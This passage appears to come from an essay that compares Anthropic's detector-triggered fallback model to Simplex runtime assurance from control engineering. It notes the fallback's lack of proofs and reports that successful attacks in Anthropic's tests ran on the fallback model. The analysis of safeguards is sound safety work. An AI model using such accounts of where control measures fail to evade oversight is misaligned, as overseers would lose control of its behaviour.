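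Such a system also lacks a trusted controller. Nobody has proved anything about the fallback model, Opus 4.8, comparable to the proof engineers can give that braking stops a car. In Anthropic's audit, falling back made behaviour slightly worse, and paddo reads the Fable 5.1 card as showing that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. The fallback still limits what an attacker can get, provided that the detector fires in time.

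More recent work extends runtime assurance, the general name for this approach, to learned controllers. In classic Simplex, the trusted controller stays in charge after a switch, much as Anthropic's fallback keeps the rest of a conversation. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) added a way to return control to the neural controller and to retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action. *Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2023) also describes filters that change a controller's command only as much as safety requires, similar to a gate with continuous strength. Both approaches still rely on a mathematical model of the physical system they protect.
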